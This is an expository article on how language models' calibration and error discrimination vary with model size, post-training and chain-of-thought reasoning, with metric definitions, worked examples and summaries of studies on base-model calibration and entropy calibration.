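# How calibration and error discrimination change with model scale and capability

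## What calibration and error discrimination measure

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. For most answers, one can also get a confidence score between 0 and 1, either from those probabilities or by asking the model. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. For example, a perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Error discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of whether the scores match how often it is right. Many papers call error discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, a term from psychology.

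Good calibration often occurs without good error discrimination, and vice versa. How each changes as models get larger, go through more training and answer more questions correctly has to be measured. The results will help show whether the strongest models' mistakes will become harder to detect from the models' confidence.

The practical importance of calibration and error discrimination is clearest when someone has to check a model's work but cannot check all of it. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from cancer research. Clinicians go through each patient's treatment history and decide, at every change of drugs, whether a new "line of therapy" has begun. A language model (GPT-5-mini in this study) can make these decisions for every patient, but it gets some of them wrong, so the clinicians have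 to choose which patients to review.

The study simulated that choice on 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already worked through. With patients picked at random, the clinicians had to review 81.9% of the cohort before the share of patients with an uncaught error fell to 5%. Starting with the patients for whom the model reported the lowest confidence cut this to 62.2%. A confidence score built from the clinicians' own earlier corrections cut it to 44.6%, and an oracle that sent only wrong cases to review needed 29.8%. The model's self-reported confidence achieved a bit over a third of the reduction that a perfect ordering would have.

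The clinicians need only a ranking of the patients to choose which one to review next, so it doesn't matter whether "8 out of 10" really means 80%. Calibration matters when they decide whether they can stop reviewing. Oni and colleagues estimate the error remaining in the cohort by adding up one minus the confidence for every unreviewed patient, and this estimate is only as good as the calibration of those confidences.

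### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this directly on a finite test, since few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort the answers into bins of equal width, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

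$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0 is a perfect score.

ECE can understate miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. It also depends on the number of bins, which is a free choice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10 for the same set of confidences. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore deserve little weight.

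### Error discrimination and abstention

The standard measure of error discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots, for every possible cutoff, the share of right answers above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it has a simpler reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $R$ for the set of right answers, $W$ for the set of wrong ones, $n_R$ and $n_W$ for their sizes and $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$,

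$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and a tie earns half credit. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) points out that this is the long-established Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic. A value of 0.5 means discrimination is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

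The formula for discrimination uses only the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the extreme example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one, and so has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration.

Abstention, which means declining to answer or passing an answer on for review because confidence is low, depends on discrimination. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe a system that answers when confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence discriminates well, raises accuracy on the questions that are still answered. If every right answer had higher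 confidence than every wrong one, a model with 62% accuracy could in principle answer 62% of the questions without a mistake.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a test with exactly that accuracy. Its system chose each answer by a vote among four attempts and got 62 of 100 questions right. A small statistical model then computed a confidence for each answer from easily computed signals, such as how many attempts agreed. These confidences had an AUROC of 0.833. Of the 50 answers with the highest confidence, 47 were right. A reviewer who checked only the other 50 would have found 35 of the 38 mistakes.

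The three wrong answers that passed are confident errors, meaning their confidence is as high as that of typical right answers. Any threshold that removes them also removes right answers. In a test on financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) let reviewers check 20% of the answers and measured what share of the confident errors each method selected for review. Methods that ranked answers by signals from the models' outputs caught 7–25%, while random selection would catch 20% on average. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations caught 26–40%.

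### The Brier score

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The score splits into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Group the answers by confidence level. Let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$, and let $\bar{y}$ be overall accuracy. A right answer in the group costs $(1-p_k)^2$ and a wrong one costs $p_k^2$, so the average cost in the group is

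$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. Averaged over the groups, the second equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the variance of accuracy between groups. Putting the pieces together:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Here reliability is the average squared calibration gap, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$. Resolution is the variance of accuracy between groups, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, and uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

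Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Despite its name, a high value is bad. Resolution is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. It is closely related to discrimination but ignores direction. If a model gave high confidence to all its wrong answers and low confidence to all its right ones, its AUROC would be 0, but its resolution would be the same as if the two confidence levels were swapped.

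The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy. It equals the Brier score of someone who always gives the overall accuracy as their confidence, which is why *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recommends it as a benchmark. In the test with 62 right answers out of 100, that benchmark was 0.236, and the confidence score achieved 0.147. The uncertainty term also makes raw Brier scores misleading for comparing models. Constant confidence that matches the accuracy but has no discrimination scores 0.24 at 60% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%, so a more accurate model can have a much better Brier score even if its confidence is no more informative.

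The decomposition can reveal differences that ECE misses. Ghosh and colleagues compared kinds of confidence on 842 questions put to models from Qwen2.5, a family with openly released weights. Confidence that the models stated in words had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.033 against 0.068, with 10 bins). But stated confidence had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After recalibration, it was close to average accuracy on nearly every question, which keeps ECE low but gives a reviewer little help in finding errors.

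### Two models compared

The same trap appears in a cleaner form in an example from Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The formulas above produce these values:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
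| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |

Four fifths of Model B's answers have 95% confidence and 100% accuracy, a gap of 0.05. The other fifth have 60% confidence and 0% accuracy, a gap of 0.60. Model B's ECE is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Model A's AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

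Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and a reviewer has time to check 200 answers from each. Model A makes 100 mistakes, and its confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong. Checking 200 answers at random will catch about 20 mistakes and miss about 80. Model B makes 200 mistakes, all at 60% confidence, and no other answers have that confidence. The reviewer can catch every mistake by checking those 200 answers. Model B is more useful despite its lower accuracy and much worse ECE.

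Which model leaves fewer mistakes depends on how much the reviewer can check. With time for 100 checks, Model A would leave about 90 mistakes and Model B would leave 100. Model B does better only above around 111 checks. With no review, Model A is better, because discrimination helps only when a person or system acts on it.

Model A is also a special case. A model can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination only if it gives every answer the same confidence, as *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes for forecasts in general. If a calibrated model's confidence varies at all, its higher-confidence answers are right more often, so it has some discrimination. Low ECE is therefore more informative when confidence is well spread out, and readers can't judge how informative it is when a paper reports ECE without the spread.

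### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Replacing every 95% with 100% and every 60% with 0% would fix Model B's poor calibration, bringing its ECE to 0. No such remapping can improve Model A's error discrimination, because every answer it gives at 90% would still share a single confidence value.

Applying a strictly increasing function $f$ to every confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and $f(c_i) > f(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$. ECE and the reliability term can change a great deal, since they depend on the scores' values.

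The most popular rescaling method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$ before this conversion, with $T$ chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. On a question with two options, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Confidence of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (7 to 1), and 80% (4 to 1) becomes about 67% (2 to 1). If the model was right 87.5% and 67% of the time at those two levels, calibration is now perfect, and the order of the answers by confidence is unchanged. With two options, a single temperature can't change confidence from above 50% to below it, so Model B's 60% would need a method with an offset as well as a multiplier, such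 as Platt scaling.

Rabanser and Papernot discuss a small exception, which is that temperature scaling can change the order of questions by confidence when there are more than two options. Take one question where the options have probabilities of 70%, 30% and almost nothing, and another with 78%, 11% and 11%. At a temperature of 2, top confidence becomes about 60% for the first question and 57% for the second, so the order flips. This happens because the change in the top probability depends on the probabilities of the other options. The effect is usually small. In their experiments with image classifiers, temperature scaling improved ECE but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance because it reordered the predictions.

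The temperature setting that makes a language model's output more or less random is the same operation as temperature scaling, used for a different purpose. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes which option ranks highest. But the rule about AUROC applies only to a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't cover sampling at a different temperature, which produces different answers and different mistakes.

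Poor calibration is therefore often easy to fix with a few hundred labelled examples of the right kind of question, but improving discrimination requires a signal that better separates correct answers from errors.

### Where the confidence number comes from

Researchers commonly measure a language model's confidence in four ways, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating them as interchangeable.

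Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities that the model gives to the words of its answer, or to an option letter on a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, researchers usually average the log-probabilities over the tokens so that length alone does not lower confidence. A weakness of this method is that the probability depends on the answer's wording and context. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured their probabilities again, changing only the text before each answer. Average AUROC was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The models' stated confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, between the two token-probability results.

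P(True) asks the model to grade its own answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical version, in which the prompt contains the question and the model's full response and asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. The probability of the "true" option is used as the confidence. Like token probabilities, this method requires access to numbers that many commercial providers hide.

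Sampling-based confidence can be computed from the model's text output alone. The model answers the same question $K$ times, and confidence is the share of answers that agree in meaning with the most common one. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one and allow at most ten different confidence values. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its confidence in that wrong answer is 100%.

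Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model states when asked. It is easy to obtain and works with any chatbot, but it tends to be coarse. In 2023, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the examples, which limits how well the number can separate right answers from wrong ones. The wording of the request also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues asked their Qwen models for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a two-point penalty for a wrong one. Under those rules, a model should answer if it is more than two-thirds sure, but the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

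Which signal is best depends on the model and the measure. In the Qwen2.5 comparison above, agreement among samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that reason at length before answering and found the opposite ranking with few samples. On science and engineering questions, stated confidence from a single attempt had an AUROC of 0.738, while agreement between two attempts had 0.666. Averaging the two signals over two attempts gave 0.802. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions and found that agreement correlated better with correctness, while stated confidence gave higher accuracy under abstention. With so few questions, neither difference is strong evidence.

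We can infer little about one signal from a finding about another without testing both. For example, a model's token probabilities can become less calibrated while its stated confidence becomes better calibrated. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

### Base models, post-training, scale and capability

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues documents but isn't specifically trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This includes instruction tuning (imitating good responses to requests), preference training (favouring responses that people or other models rate higher) and reinforcement learning on scored tasks.

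This difference limits which signals researchers can compare. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 30 models. The base models needed two worked examples in the prompt to give an answer and a confidence in the right format, while the instruction-tuned models got a plain instruction. Even when a model follows the format, its stated confidence may be uninformative. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a base model with its post-trained version, but had to drop the test because the base model used essentially only two of the five possible labels, "certain" and "no idea". Token probabilities and sampling are usually safer for comparing a model before and after post-training.

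Scale and capability are also distinct. Scale means parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), training data and computation. Capability is how well a model performs, usually measured by its accuracy on a stated test. The two mostly rise together within one generation of a model family, but not across generations, because developers keep improving their data and methods. A newer small model can therefore outperform an older large one. Post-training also changes measured capability without changing the model's size. Cacioli tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same trivia questions, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 63%. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, at 8 billion parameters each, scored 48% and 58%.

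"Larger models are better calibrated" and "more capable models are better calibrated" are separate claims. Comparing model sizes within one family gives evidence for the first. Testing the second requires models that differ in accuracy for many reasons, not just size. The corresponding claim about error discrimination is harder to test, since AUROC can differ between two models merely because one is more accurate.

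## Theory: why pretraining should produce calibration, and what it predicts about scale

Pretraining only teaches a language model to predict the next token, so any match between its confidence and its accuracy is a by-product. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models should have this match and when it should fail. Their explanation covers sampling-based confidence and doesn't explicitly depend on model size.

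During pretraining, a model's loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that text. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. It could lower its loss by moving some probability from the favourite answer to the alternatives whenever its confidence is 70%. Developers use enormous amounts of computation to lower this loss, so a well-trained model should already have learned such a simple correction.

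The rest of the theory works out which improvements count as easy.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A model can answer the same question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". It gives each of these texts its own probability, even though they mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a "collapsing function", which groups all possible answers by meaning. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in it.

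The model's confidence is the probability of its largest group, which researchers estimate by sampling. The model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. Accuracy here is therefore that of a vote among the samples, not of a single reply, and the difference becomes important when models reason before answering.

### Why calibration means that no simple adjustment helps

Take all the questions on which the model has confidence $c$, and let $a$ be its accuracy on them. Now multiply the probability of every text in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. A negative $\tau$ lowers the model's confidence and a positive one raises it. Before rescaling, the probabilities sum to $1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}$, so the average loss on the reference answers changes by

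$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of this function at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If confidence is higher than accuracy, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if confidence is lower, a small positive $\tau$ lowers it. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no $\tau$ lowers the loss. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any confidence level, would reduce its loss.

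Nakkiran and colleagues call the second condition local loss optimality, and they prove the equivalence for any way of grouping answers. "Local" means the model only has to beat slightly adjusted versions of itself. It can meet the condition even if it is far from the best possible model and wrong about most questions.

In the example with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best adjustment lowers confidence to 60%, which by the formula reduces loss by about 0.023 per question (in natural logarithms). If accuracy were 68%, the best adjustment would reduce loss by only about 0.001. The reduction shrinks with the square of the gap, so training puts little pressure on small gaps, and the theory supports approximate calibration better than exact calibration.

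Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved the connection between calibration and local loss optimality for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They also show that minimising the loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose two classes are equally common, with values spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first and between −1 and 3 for the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half in the overlap, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so even the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. A simple remapping of the outputs would fix this. Logistic regression can't represent that remapping, but a deep neural network usually can with a few extra layers.

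### When a language model can make the adjustment

Adjusting the probability of an answer is harder for a language model than for an ordinary classifier, because the model outputs one token at a time instead of assigning a probability to each meaning. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, before it is clear how the sentence will continue.

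Nakkiran and colleagues derive what the change would have to be. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if it continues with a given token. Then

$$\text{new probability of the token} \;\propto\; \text{old probability} \times \left(1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose 70% of a model's answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" mean Canberra and 30% mean Sydney, but the model should be only 60% confident on questions like this. The required $e^{\tau}$ is about 0.64. An answer that starts with "Canberra" has $g = 1$, and rescaling lowers this token's probability by a seventh. "Sydney" has $g = 0$, and rescaling raises its probability by a third. If sentences that start with "The" go on to name Canberra 70% of the time, the probability of "The" stays the same and the adjustment happens later, where the sentence names the city.

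Only $g$ is new in the formula. A theorem in the paper shows that a small circuit added to the network could make the adjustment if the network already had access to $g$ at each step. The adjustment requires information about which answer the model is likely to give, but not about which answer is right.

The full argument has three links, and only one of them has a complete proof:

| Link in the argument | Status |
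|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment by confidence level lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker statement about small and slightly larger networks |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved only that a small circuit could represent it, not that training would find it |

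Nakkiran and colleagues simplify the last condition for their experiments. They predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the groups. Testing this condition doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can predict calibration on questions that nobody has graded.

The argument also assumes that questions come from the distribution the model was trained on. The paper argues that pretraining data is so broad that models behave as if they had been trained on each common type of question, such as trivia. It expects an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions, because popular wrong answers are likely to be frequent in the training text. This is reasonable, but without an independent test of what counts as "in distribution", a defender of the theory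 could explain away miscalibration on almost any dataset.

### Tests on base models

The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no such guarantee for models trained with other objectives or models that reason before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families.

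They used four sets of open-ended questions. GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level maths. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen to be hard for older GPT models. They took 10,000 questions from each set, or all of them if there were fewer. The prompt contained five worked examples, and each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1.

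The models answered in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for maths only) a chain of thought, which is written reasoning followed by an answer. In the sentence style, the examples varied in structure so that the same answer would appear in many wordings. A separate language model then extracted the core of each sentence. For the trivia and factual questions, it also judged which answers meant the same thing. The measure of calibration was a smoothed version of ECE.

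| Model and answer style | What the theory predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, full sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident on both maths sets |
| Instruct, word, phrase or sentence | No guarantee | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruct, chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

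"Instruct" models here are those that have been post-trained. The similar results for short answers and full sentences are evidence that calibration doesn't depend on how answers are worded, which the theory requires.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which served as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely disclose how much data and computation they used. A small base model gets far fewer questions right than a large one, but its confidence is also lower by about the same amount.

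For sampling-based confidence in base models, this result contradicts both earlier claims, that larger models are better calibrated and that more capable ones are, because even the smallest and least capable models are already well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues note that studies of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions did find that calibration improved with size.

The plots for overconfident configurations need more careful reading because the maximum calibration error depends on accuracy. A model that puts all its probability on one answer to every question has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and no overconfident model can do worse. This maximum falls as accuracy rises, so calibration error can shrink simply because there are fewer mistakes to be overconfident about. The paper reports little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond this effect.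 Among underconfident configurations, calibration error tended to fall when accuracy was nearly perfect, but the paper expresses doubt that this pattern is robust.

They also tested the condition that the model can predict its own answers. They added a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter) to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained the adapter to predict the model's final answers to GSM8K problems directly from the question, using the model's own 50 samples per question as targets. For the chain-of-thought style, this meant predicting the answer the reasoning would reach without doing the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's real distribution of answers.

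The original model was well calibrated where the predictions were close and usually miscalibrated where they were far off. The predictions were far off in the chain-of-thought cases and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences, which was also miscalibrated. That last case is the most informative of the fifteen because the condition detects the miscalibration, while the simple rule "base models that answer directly are calibrated" misses it. The other cases mostly separate chain of thought from direct answers, and the test covers only one dataset and one family of models, so it is modest evidence for the mechanism.

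### What preference training changes

The proof of equivalence depends on the pretraining loss. Instruction tuning by imitation uses the same loss on different text, so the theory gives some reason to expect models to stay calibrated after it. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives, so the proof does not cover them.

Maximising a reward leads to overconfidence, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model has good grounds for giving one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it gives each answer that often, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only right answers will therefore push the model towards always giving the first answer. Its sampling-based confidence in that answer will rise to 100%, but the answer will still have only a 60%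 chance of being right.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version instruction-tuned by imitation, and that tuned version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. All three have the same size and architecture, so the comparison isolates the type of training well, though it covers only one model lineage.

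*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a closely related explanation called *preference collapse*, in which training on human preferences leads a model to neglect alternative answers that could be correct and concentrate its probability on a few. If the base model is well calibrated and post-training damages that calibration, the base model could help repair it. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to recalibrate its post-trained version without labelled answers.

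### Why base models that reason are underconfident

Chain of thought violates the condition that the model can predict its answer before it starts to write. On a hard maths problem, the model reasons in order to reach an answer it could not have produced immediately. If its confidence were too low, reducing the loss would mean favouring, from the first token, every line of reasoning that ends in its most common answer. The model can't do this if it doesn't yet know what that answer will be.

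This explains why miscalibration can persist. It takes the form of underconfidence because the final answer is chosen by vote. On GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 chains of thought was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the chains reached it. Suppose 30 of the 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 make mistakes that lead to many different numbers. Confidence is 60%, but the vote gives the right answer. If this happens on every problem, accuracy is 100% and the calibration error is 0.4.

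The models are underconfident here only if their confidence is compared with the accuracy of the voted answer. In the same example, a user who sampled one chain at random would get the right answer 60% of the time, so 60% confidence is accurate for a single reply. The maths did not cause the underconfidence, since the same base models were calibrated on the same datasets when they answered immediately.

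All four datasets have short final answers that are easy to compare. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) leaves open whether calibration by meaning persists when an answer depends on many connected reasoning steps.

### Why image classifiers were different

The finding that size makes no difference is surprising because Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger image classifiers were more accurate but more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a 5-layer network from the 1990s had an ECE of 4.85%, while a modern 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Making networks deeper or wider generally increased ECE. Temperature scaling reduced the large network's ECE to 1.26%, so most of its miscalibration was uniform overconfidence.

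They traced this to the way the networks kept training. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can increase its confidence more. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% even as the loss on those images got worse. A developer who cares about accuracy would keep training and end up with a more accurate but more overconfident network.

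By 2021 the pattern had weakened. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, but they were better calibrated on altered or unfamiliar ones. Size could not fully explain the differences between families, and the authors suspected that architecture was a major cause.

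Błasiok and colleagues argue that training makes a network locally optimal for its training loss, but calibration on new images requires local optimality for the loss on new images. Older classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, so the two losses differed. With massive datasets, they are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

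One result from Minderer and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well. They compared models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and found that the amount of data had no consistent effect on calibration. For one network, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The explanation could still be right, because all these models were then trained further on the same ImageNet images, where they could still overfit, and temperature scaling removes the average overconfidence that the explanation is mainly about. But more data alone doesn't fully explain why newer classifiers improved.

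In the same study, the relation between accuracy and ECE after temperature scaling was close to a straight line across one set of image models, but the number of bins determined whether it sloped up or down. With many bins, each contains few answers, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate ECE. This bias is smaller for more accurate models, so calibration could appear to improve with capability when only the bias has changed.

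### Long texts and entropy calibration

The theory so far concerns questions with a definite answer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study stories, articles and code, where there is no single right answer to be confident in. They compare two averages. The log loss is the model's average surprise at human text, and the entropy is its average surprise at text it writes itself. With $\hat{p}$ for the probability that the model gives to a text,

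$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}\left[-\log \hat{p}\,\right], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\left[-\log \hat{p}\,\right]$$

A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy $H$ equals its log loss $L$. If entropy is higher than log loss, the model is underconfident and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the model is overconfident and its text tends to repeat itself or copy training data. Entropy calibration is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration because it compares overall averages, not each level of confidence. It is like checking that a model with 80% average confidence is right 80% of the time overall.

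When a base model generates text, its entropy per token starts close to its log loss on human text but rises as the text gets longer. The log loss per token on human text stays flat or falls slightly. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. In training, the model predicts the next token of a human text, but when it generates, it continues its own slightly flawed text.

Cao and colleagues analyse a simple model to predict how this should change with scale. The model is trained on $m$ tokens drawn from a power law, in which the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. It then generates text by sampling from those training tokens. If it generates a token that appeared only once in training, it "derails", and all later tokens come from a distribution with higher entropy.

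The question is then how often the model will produce such a rare token. Tokens seen about once are those with a probability of around $1/m$, and these have a rank of around $m^{1/\alpha}$. There are roughly $m^{1/\alpha}$ of them, and each makes up $1/m$ of the training data, so the chance of derailing at any step is

$$q \;\propto\; m^{1/\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{m} \;=\; m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

When $q$ is small, the extra entropy at step $t$ is proportional to $q\,t$, so total miscalibration also scales with $q$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent $1/\alpha - 1$ approaches zero. More data makes previously rare tokens familiar but also introduces new rare ones. Linguists have known since the 1930s that $\alpha$ is close to 1 in human text. The code dataset had an $\alpha$ of 1.5, meaning that rare tokens make up a smaller share of it than of human text.

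The paper then measures entropy calibration in four families of base models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. For 5,000 examples per dataset, each model received 128 tokens of context and continued the text, up to 1,024 tokens. The exponents below describe how calibration error changes with model size. They are comparable with the theory if developers increase data in proportion to parameters.

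| Dataset | Power law $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted, older families (Llama 2, Pythia) | Fitted, newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all families, the fitted exponents were around −0.05 for the two kinds of text and −0.3 for code. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing calibration error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data, and the 144-fold increase in size from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model would reduce the error by only about 39%. With an exponent of −0.3, a tenfold reduction would take around 2,000 times as much data, and the same increase in size would reduce the error by about 78%.

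The theory is crude, but it correctly predicts the contrast between text and code. The details fit less well. The formula requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, which isn't true of the Wikipedia data, and newer model families improve faster on text than it predicts. Cao and colleagues speculate that newer models benefit from a late stage of pretraining on cleaner, less varied data. The link between rare tokens and the measured exponents is still tentative, because there are only three datasets and little public information about training data.

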